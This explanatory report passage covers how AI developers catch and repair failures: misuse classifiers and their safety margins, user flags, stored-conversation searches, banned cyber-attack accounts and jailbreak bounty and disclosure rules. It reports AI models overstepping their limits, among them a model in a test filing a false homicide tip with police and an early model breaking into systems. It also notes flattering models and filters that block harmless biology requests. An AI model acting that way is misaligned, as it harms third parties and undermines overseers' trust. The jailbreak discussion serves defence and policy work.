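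The filter is still very useful, because it reduces harmful answers from 1,000 a day to 50. At that rate, the service takes sixty days to produce the 3,000 harmful answers that an unfiltered service would produce in three. A developer with a good filter can therefore take longer over a repair and still do less damage. This holds only while attackers keep trying a mixture of techniques. If they find and share one that reliably gets past the classifier, the delay before a fix matters as much for that technique as it would without a filter.

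### The safety margin

Anthropic sets the classifier's threshold well within the range of harmless requests, so that it also blocks some that are probably harmless as a precaution. These blocked requests form the safety margin. Many of the classifier's mistakes near the threshold therefore involve requests that would have done no damage.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A criminal and a professional tester may send the same request, but the professional has the system owner's permission. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, are mostly defensive, but Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. The fourth category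 is benign work, such as debugging, and any block there is a false positive.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. To soften the effect, it passed blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifier it added in June 2026, after the Amazon report, caused more false positives in routine coding.

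Classifiers can also block harmless exchanges, as biology shows most clearly. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its classifiers blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company believed the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that legitimate and harmful research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted the false positives to release it for everything else.

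On 7 August 2026, Anthropic loosened the filter. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then updated the training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The filter still blocked work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

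The 85% figure measures how much less the filter interfered with users, but it doesn't show whether the new filter misses more dangerous requests than the old one. If the classifier has become better at distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate ones, as Anthropic says, users benefit with little loss of safety. If only the threshold has moved, some of that benefit comes from a smaller safety margin. The change reached users 59 days after the launch, including almost three weeks when the model was offline. False positives therefore have an exposure window too, in which the filter hinders legitimate users until a fix reaches them.

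Anthropic also tried a hidden filter for requests about developing advanced AI models. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. But users could not tell when it affected their answers, and many AI researchers objected. Anthropic apologised within days and made the filter visible, telling Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

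### Which harms and which developers

Anthropic first used blocking classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its list for Fable 5 was much longer:

- cyberattacks
- biology and chemistry
- distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model
- building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI

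Coverage also differs between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 has a cyber filter with the same two stages, a probe and then a stronger model. The filter checks what the user types and what the model reads from files, search results and connected tools. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 doesn't divert biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

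OpenAI uses a similar two-stage filter for biology, including in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier first checks whether an exchange is about biology, and only biology exchanges go to the second monitor, which uses more compute. Anthropic trains its first stage to look for jailbreak attempts directly. Checking the topic is simpler, but ordinary biology questions will then make up a large share of what reaches the second stage.

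These filters mostly cover a few kinds of severe misuse. They do much less to stop malfunctions, such as a model flattering its users or an agent submitting the wrong form. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could also write rules for a model's own misbehaviour. This is harder when the same action is acceptable in some situations but not others, because the classifier would need information about what the user had authorised. With open-weight models, anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out any separate classifier.

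### Holding back a release until the filters improve

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

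The six weeks in that headline refer to Anthropic's separate decision to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, for the following model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that this delay was mainly meant to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. The pause on releases depends on the quality of the classifiers, not on a fixed date.

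In June, Anthropic faced a similar choice with Fable 5 and released the model with a very wide safety margin, but this time it chose to wait. A pause, while it lasts, prevents all public misuse of the new model, but it also withholds the model from everyone who would have used it well. A wide margin affects only the people whose requests fall inside it, if the classifier is robust enough to stop serious attacks.

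Holding back a public release also does not prevent failures inside the company, where staff may already be using the model as an agent. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls.

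## User reports and the developer's own monitoring

When a failure gets past the tests and the classifiers, the developer usually learns of it from someone outside the company or finds it in its own records. This section covers reports from ordinary users, since researchers mostly use separate channels.

### What a thumbs-down records

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Google relies on reporting tools built into its products even for jailbreaks. It has argued against a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

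Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe trying Google's reporting tools. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. After clicking the thumbs-down, a user can choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action". Google doesn't acknowledge the report, and the user can't track it. A second form, for legal problems, asks why the content is unlawful in the user's country and warns that Google may take no action. Neither form has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, rather than the particular answer it produced.

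This omission matters less for a malfunction than for a jailbreak. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the conversation probably contains most of what an engineer needs. One harmful answer from a jailbreak doesn't show which part of the prompt got past the safeguards or what else the same technique would unlock, so an engineer who sees only that answer may fix too little.

The trial covered only Google's forms and showed only what a user sees. A user can't tell whether staff read some of the reports, software sorts them, or Google just counts them.

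The number of useful reports also depends on how many people notice a failure and bother to report it:

**flags per day = v·p·n·r**

As before, v·p is the number of failures per day. Users notice a share n of those failures and report a share r of the ones they notice. If a service has 1,000 failures a day, and users notice 10% of them and report 1% of those they notice, the developer receives one relevant report a day.

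That flag is one of many. If users give a thumbs-down to one in 10,000 of a billion daily answers, the service collects 100,000 flags a day. Chance alone would move that total by about 300 from one day to the next (the square root of 100,000), so one extra flag would not be noticeable. Labels help a great deal. If one flag in 1,000 carries the label "Took a harmful action", a small team could read all 100 of those flags each day.

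These rates are made up for illustration, but the contrast between rare and widespread failures holds for a broad range of values. An update that spoils 1% of answers would cause 10 million failures a day and, at the same rates of noticing and reporting, 10,000 extra flags. The developer could see that increase in the total within a day. A failure that happens ten times a day would produce one flag every hundred days, on average.

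### Failures that users don't report

The calculation used the same n and r for every failure. In practice both vary enormously, so the reports that reach a developer are not a representative sample of what has gone wrong.

Users almost never report jailbreaks, because the person who notices the failure wanted it to happen. With flattery, users often don't notice that the model is only agreeing with them. They may even click the thumbs-up, which is part of how GPT-4o became so flattering in 2025. Plausible factual errors are also hard to notice, because people often ask about things they don't know.

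A failure can harm people who aren't users. If a model helps write a program that steals passwords, the victims have no conversation to flag and may never learn that AI was involved.

Users are much better at reporting failures that get in their way than failures that don't. They notice when a model refuses a harmless request, insults them or breaks the code they're working on, and they have good reason to complain. Three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that many users had complained that the model's safeguards were too broad. The jailbreak that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon.

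Complaints of this kind are good evidence that a filter is blocking harmless requests, and Anthropic later loosened its biology filter. But they're a poor guide to how strict a filter should be overall, because hardly anyone complains when it lets a harmful request through. A developer who judged a filter by complaints alone would keep loosening it.

### Searching stored conversations

A developer can look for unreported misuse by storing conversations and searching them afterwards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all of the model's prompts and answers for 30 days, on every platform that offered it. Because Anthropic already stored conversations from consumer accounts, the new rule mainly affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, whose prompts and answers it had not previously kept.

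Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of versions of a prompt before one works, and a spying or extortion campaign can consist of many steps that each look ordinary.

A longer record makes it easier to tell attackers from innocent users, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an innocent user has 1,000 exchanges a month and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, an average of one every two months. If these errors are random, about one such user in 6,000 will be blocked five or more times in a month, which is still about 17,000 people in every 100 million. Fewer than one in a billion will be blocked ten or more times. An attacker who makes 200 attempts against a filter that stops 95% of them will be blocked about 190 times.

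Real errors aren't random, however, and most of the innocent accounts with ten blocks would belong to people whose work keeps triggering the filter, like the chemistry teacher in the earlier example. To tell these users from attackers, a person or an automated system has to examine what they wrote. Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts, which brings the count for each one closer to normal.

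Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic deletes conversations at the end of that period unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. These limits protect customers' privacy, but they also make it unlikely that a person will see a new kind of failure if the automated systems don't recognise it.

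Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use a model on these terms. Anthropic changed course less than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, in which a customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage. Automated systems search a rolling window of the customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen login details. They send any alerts to the customer's own staff to investigate, and Anthropic's staff don't have to review anything.

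Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. In the same announcement, it argued that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it isn't enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. By its own reasoning, its monitoring of these customers is weaker until then. The risk may be modest if they are mostly established companies with security teams, although Anthropic says some misuse involves login details stolen from such companies.

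Sending alerts to the customer makes sense when a thief is using the customer's account, because the customer can cut off access. It works less well for a new jailbreak, because only Anthropic can retrain the classifier. The time to report now includes however long the customer takes to pass the alert on, if the customer does so at all. OpenAI has announced a system with a similar aim, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

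### What 832 banned accounts reveal

When an investigation confirms misuse, the developer can ban the account. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat intelligence team had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

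Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, including 560 (67%) that used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one compromised computer to others on the same network (lateral movement), but these accounts had some of the highest risk scores.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of the threat the attacker poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. A more traditional formula would multiply these, so an account that had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding them keeps such an account visible, which suits a developer because it can often see somebody preparing an attack but not what happens afterwards.

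An attacker's risk score was only weakly related to the number of techniques they used (r = 0.27) and to their technical skill (r = 0.28, after removing skill from the score itself), so simple rules based on either would be unreliable for spotting dangerous accounts. The only actor with a score of 100 ran a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. That actor used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but had Claude carry out many stages of the attack on its own. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to detect the behaviour associated with high scores.

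By the time that campaign was discovered, the attackers had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Banning an account prevents further attacks from that account, but it doesn't recover stolen data.

The study can't tell us how many attackers Anthropic never caught. Biologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods could help. Suppose automated safeguards find 500 malicious accounts, investigators working independently find 400, and 100 accounts appear on both lists. The investigators have found a fifth of the accounts on the automated list. If they have also found a fifth of all malicious accounts, the total is

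500 × 400 ÷ 100 = 2,000

The two methods together found 800 different accounts, so 1,200 of the estimated 2,000 would remain undetected. To make this estimate, a developer would have to record which method found each account. The estimate would probably be too low, because an attacker who hides well from one method is likely to hide well from the other.

Undetected accounts also make trends hard to interpret. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers are becoming more dangerous, but accept that better detection may have contributed. A plausible improvement in detection could explain the whole rise. If Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts, and no better at catching the others, the share would rise by the same amount even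 if the attackers hadn't changed.

Some further evidence suggests the change was real. In the second half of the year, attackers asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered, such as listing the networks' accounts, and less help with developing tools. But this evidence also comes from the accounts that Anthropic caught. The researchers then kept only the accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have left out people Anthropic banned before they had done much.

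### The false police tip

Monitoring can miss a malfunction for months even when the developer has a complete record. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic sells the model to customers, but this incident happened in one of the company's own tests. All the cases in Anthropic's October report came from evaluations or internal use.

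The test asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions but did not tell the model to avoid forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page contained no description of the killer.

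The police website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This kept detectives from wasting time on the tip, but it also removed the best chance that somebody outside Anthropic would notice it. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic published its own account two days after that. Most of the delay therefore came before Anthropic found the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology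 companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

By the time it published the report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This stops the problem in the company's tests but doesn't affect customers' agents, which may also fill in forms. Any repair for those agents has to come from other measures, such as the changes Anthropic says it is making to its training.

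Two other incidents took a similar time or longer to come to light:

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Affected organisation told |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Breaches of Australian government websites (OpenAI) | June 2026 | August | September |

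In each case the developer found the failure itself. Three incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay, and the table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can't include failures nobody has found yet.

### Looking harder, and sooner

Anthropic initially missed the Opus 4.6 break-in, partly because it wanted to disclose its other incidents quickly. It had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access.

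The later search of 481 million transcripts found all four known break-ins again. This is a useful but small check that the search worked, since one that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search found no other cases as severe, but the police tip was discovered less than three weeks after Anthropic published that result. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious, but it shows that a developer can run a very large search for one kind of failure and still not know about another.

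Checking an agent's actions as they happen cuts the time to notice a failure from months to moments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because Anthropic had deliberately given the model web access in that test.

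Developers will therefore still need to search past records for failures that no live monitor detects, and they can do so only while the records exist. Anthropic still had the logs of its own test after 72 days. If a business customer's agent had sent the same tip using Fable 5 under the 30-day rule, and no automated system had flagged it, Anthropic would have deleted the record in mid-August, six weeks before it found the actual tip.

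## Bug bounties and disclosure programmes

People who misuse a jailbreak have good reason to keep it secret, but many others look for jailbreaks as research, paid work or a hobby and would be willing to tell the developer. Each developer's rules largely determine how quickly these reports reach the right staff. A disclosure programme gives researchers an official place to send a report and sets terms for publishing it, though unlike a bug bounty it may pay nothing.

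### From discovery to payment

OpenAI's biology bounty illustrates the usual steps. A researcher submits a short application with their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI chooses whom to accept, and those researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal what they find. They then get access to a private reporting platform and look for a universal jailbreak. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), this had to be a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology questions in a new conversation without setting off any moderation.

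OpenAI grades the submission, pays the first person to succeed, and may pay smaller amounts for partial success. It also decides when and how to fix the flaw. The NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message, so the researcher can't publish any of these without OpenAI's consent, even after the fix.

When OpenAI opened the first of these programmes in July 2025, it offered $25,000 for one jailbreak that worked on ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with several jailbreaks. The GPT-5.5 programme had five questions and the same top reward. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000, extended the bounty to GPT-5.6 and made it permanent.

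The earlier programmes suited people who wanted to look for a jailbreak better than people who already had one. OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5 bounty on 25 August 2025, but testing did not start until 16 September. Someone who had a working jailbreak on the first day would have waited 22 days, and OpenAI might not have accepted them. The permanent programme takes applications all year and has no fixed start date, but OpenAI still vets applicants.

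Anthropic runs a similar bounty for jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released, and later that month it moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic made the bounty invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions quickly. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums, which lets many more people contribute because they don't have to invent a jailbreak themselves.

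Average pay is low, although the rewards look large. The payouts in Anthropic's two trials of its first classifiers work out at roughly $20 and $15 an hour. A criminal might pay more for a working jailbreak. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that people may sell jailbreaks on a black market if no legitimate channels pay well.

### What each company accepts

A researcher can earn $50,000 from OpenAI for a biology jailbreak, but may earn nothing for another kind of jailbreak or for jailbreaking another company's model. The table compares the five companies' terms. The terms for Google, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 review.

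| Company | Paid programme for jailbreaks | Other ways to report a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology only, up to $50,000, by application | Separate channels for safety problems |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up to $25,000 in 2025, by invitation | An unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and email for other jailbreaks |
| Google | None | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products |
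| SpaceXAI | None | Email |
| Meta | None | None that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention |

OpenAI's largest rewards are for ordinary software flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company increased its security bounty payments in November 2026. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses, such as those for a high-quality report or a good record with the programme, can bring the total to $172,000.

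The increase doesn't extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI excluded them from the security bounty in 2023, according to TechTarget. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) also excludes them. The policy explains how the company handles reports of security flaws and when it enters them in CVE, the public catalogue of such flaws.

Researchers have a better way to report malfunctions than jailbreaks. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems (*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, 2026). Researchers can report an agent that takes a harmful action if they show that the harm is plausible and material. They can also report text that hijacks another person's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this bounty too, although it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. Quinn, writing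 for the technology site Digit, put the top payment at $7,500, while the security bounty paid up to $100,000.

Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its main security bounty. In its May 2026 rules, it asks people to email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address, and outsiders cannot tell whether the same team reads both.

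Anthropic set up the most open of these programmes after its dispute with the US government over Fable 5. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of that model without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the programme covers only one model and one kind of harm.

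The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers both how well companies test their models and how they use outside help, so Google DeepMind's C+ doesn't mean its reporting channels are as good as Anthropic's.

### Why companies treat jailbreaks differently from bugs

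Google's reason for having no disclosure programme for jailbreaks is that they require long-term work. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it wrote that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can often find the faulty code behind an ordinary software bug, correct it and check that the bug is gone, but a repair that stops one wording of a jailbreak may miss another.

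This also makes it hard to decide what to pay for. Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first report of a flaw, and pays once when several flaws have the same cause. It's much less clear whether a reworded jailbreak is a new flaw. A developer that paid for every variation could owe hundreds of rewards for one technique, but paying only for the first would give researchers little reason to report variations that still worked after the fix, even though the developer needs to know about them.

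Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's claim that the fixes require long-term effort, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. That finding partly supports Google, since fixing hundreds of jailbreaks one at a time would achieve little. But it also makes reports more valuable if each one helps a developer block a whole group of them.

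OpenAI's biology bounty shows that a company can avoid the problem of counting flaws by setting a fixed list of questions and paying for the first jailbreak that gets the model to answer them all. Google's argument therefore supports investing in research alongside a disclosure programme more than it supports having no programme. Even if a repair takes months, the developer can watch for people using the jailbreak, but only if it knows the jailbreak exists.

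### The unanswered report to xAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address xAI gave for problems with its models, and received only an automated reply. The report contained screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon.

This is one report to one company, and xAI could have read it and fixed the problem without replying. But Barton-Cooper had no way to find out, and a researcher who hears nothing can't judge whether it is safe to publish. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for several developers, has had more success through personal contacts, which most people who find a jailbreak don't have. Even with those contacts, developers dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

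Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after public criticism.

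The bill is evidence that companies worry about liability, but not that this worry stops them from answering emails. Ignoring a report may not protect a company in court, because the email shows that somebody warned it. Understaffed safety teams would explain the silence equally well, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that understaffing may be part of the reason.

Researchers also have legal worries, because trying to get dangerous answers out of a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy (a "safe harbour"), but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes emails about jailbreaks in the same document, so it's unlikely to sue somebody for sending one, but a cautious researcher might want an explicit written promise.

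### Secrecy before and after a fix

Publishing a dangerous jailbreak before the developer fixes it lets anyone use it. Suppose a jailbreak produces 50 harmful answers a day while few people know about it, and 5,000 a day once it is public. If a researcher reports it privately and the fix takes 60 days, it produces 3,000 harmful answers in total. If the researcher publishes it instead, it reaches that total in about 14 hours, so publication would reduce harm only if it led to a fix sooner than that.

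The comparison is closer when a developer ignores private reports, because the private jailbreak then keeps producing 50 harmful answers a day for as long as the model is in use. If publication forced a fix within five days, the published jailbreak would still produce 25,000 harmful answers in that time, as many as the private one would produce in 500 days. These numbers are invented, but pressuring a developer through publication does a lot of harm whenever it greatly increases the number of people using the jailbreak.

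In coordinated disclosure of ordinary software flaws, researchers traditionally agree to wait a few months before publishing, and they can still tell other affected companies privately during that time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the AI bounties require silence with no time limit. Anthropic's weapons bounty bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

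They also think these NDAs leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. If the researcher stays silent to be safe, the second company's model stays exposed after the first company has fixed its own. Anthropic explicitly allows such warnings in its security bounty and its cyber programme, and could presumably allow them in the weapons bounty too.

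Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One wrote that the work was in their field but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Such comments show that the terms put some people off, but not how many, or whether they would have found anything.

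Some details may still be worth keeping secret after a fix. Close variations of the jailbreak may work despite the patch, and the same technique may work on another developer's model. Dangerous answers about biology also remain dangerous after the model stops giving them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave largely accept this. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers notify governments at any time and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay.

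They attribute Anthropic's more open terms for cyber jailbreaks to the pressure it faced over Fable 5, rather than to a difference in risk. The timing supports this, since the programme followed directly from that dispute. But the risks also differ, because a software owner can fix a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while nobody can take back a weapon recipe once a model has revealed it. Anthropic might therefore have chosen stricter terms for biology even without outside pressure.

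### Grading a jailbreak

Developers decide how serious a reported jailbreak is, often using criteria that participants can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this encourages developers to play down flaws, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Different companies may also rate the same jailbreak very differently.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from July 2026, is an attempt at a common standard. Quartz (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it with Anthropic. Graders give a jailbreak a score on each of four axes:

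- Capability gain, the advantage over existing tools, gets the top score of 4 if the output is as good as an expert's, or speeds up experts significantly, and misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth scores 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability.
- Ease of weaponisation scores higher the less effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs, once they know the technique.
- Discoverability gets the full score if the jailbreak is public, and can get 0 if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential.

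The total of the four scores sets the level, from 0 to 4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant a threefold increase, a jailbreak at level 4 would be 27 times as serious as one at level 1. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic rated a publicly shared prompt that disabled a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack at level 4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials at level 0.

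Anthropic can raise the level if it thinks the total understates the danger, for instance when the jailbreak works together with another unfixed flaw, but it can't lower the level below the one the scores produce. This prevents a developer from overruling an inconvenient result, although the developer still chooses the scores.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is level 0 overall, whatever its other scores. The jailbreak in Anthropic's Log4Shell example therefore drops from serious in December 2021 to level 0 today, even if it is public and easy to use.

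Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it could reward slow grading, because graders use the tools available when they assess the jailbreak, not when the report arrived. If a developer waits six months, other tools may offer the same capabilities by then, and a report that would have been graded serious becomes informational. Also recording the score as of the day of the report would solve this.

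The discoverability axis would cause a different problem if companies used the scale to set rewards. Researchers who carelessly published a jailbreak would earn more than those who reported it privately, because publishing raises the score and private reporting lowers it. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this because it doesn't pay. A paid version would need to leave discoverability out of the reward calculation.

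The scale would have made the disagreement over Fable 5 clearer, though it would not have settled it. Anthropic's defence was that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which is a claim about capability gain. A critic could have challenged the score for capability gain directly, for example by testing how reliably the weaker models found them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and also want a right of appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

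### Too many reports

An open programme also attracts incorrect reports that someone has to read. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026. AI tools can write a convincing report in minutes, but an engineer may need hours to check whether the flaw is real.

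A small increase in reports can cause a long delay once a team is working at full capacity. A team that can check 20 reports a day keeps up if 15 arrive daily, but if 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 600 after 30 days. A new report then waits 30 days to be checked, which adds a month to the exposure window even if the researcher reported the flaw immediately.

Developers can reduce the load by asking for proof. Anthropic requires a working demonstration of any security flaw and may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. OpenAI's bonuses reward high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. If rules like these kept out 25 of the 40 daily reports in the example, the team could handle the remaining 15.

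Jailbreaks are harder to verify than most software flaws because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a checker who tries it three times has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing only failures. An attacker who tries it 20 times has about an 88% chance of at least one success. Checkers therefore need to run a prompt many times before dismissing it, and they can automate these runs at little expense. Judging whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon takes an expert, unless the developer has prepared the questions and marking criteria in advance, as in a bounty with a fixed list of questions.

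The case for private programmes is also stronger now that anyone with an AI tool can submit hundreds of reports. Anthropic limited its weapons bounty because it wanted to respond quickly, and that reason is more persuasive when reports arrive in such numbers. The drawback is that the company may never hear from an outsider who has found a real jailbreak. A developer could accept reports from everyone but check those from proven researchers first, as long as it also checked a sample of the rest.

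Pressure on disclosure programmes is likely to grow as AI finds more bugs. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes a plan for handling these flaws, drawn from the PHP programming language, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes.

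### Published and unpublished response times

Researchers cannot look up how long a company will take to fix a jailbreak. OpenAI aims to acknowledge security reports within three business days, and Anthropic promises to do so, but neither gives a deadline for a fix. Both companies handle most jailbreaks outside their security reporting policies, so the three-day period may not apply to jailbreak reports.

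The known repair times come from individual cases, such as the one business day OpenAI took to fix the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. These cases probably make repairs look faster than they are, because companies have more reason to publicise quick fixes than slow ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want regular figures for each model on how many jailbreaks people report, how severe they are and how long each takes to fix.

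Such figures would have to include reports that are still open, because a company that fixed nine out of ten jailbreaks in a day and never fixed the tenth could truthfully report a median of one day.

### A clearing house for AI flaws

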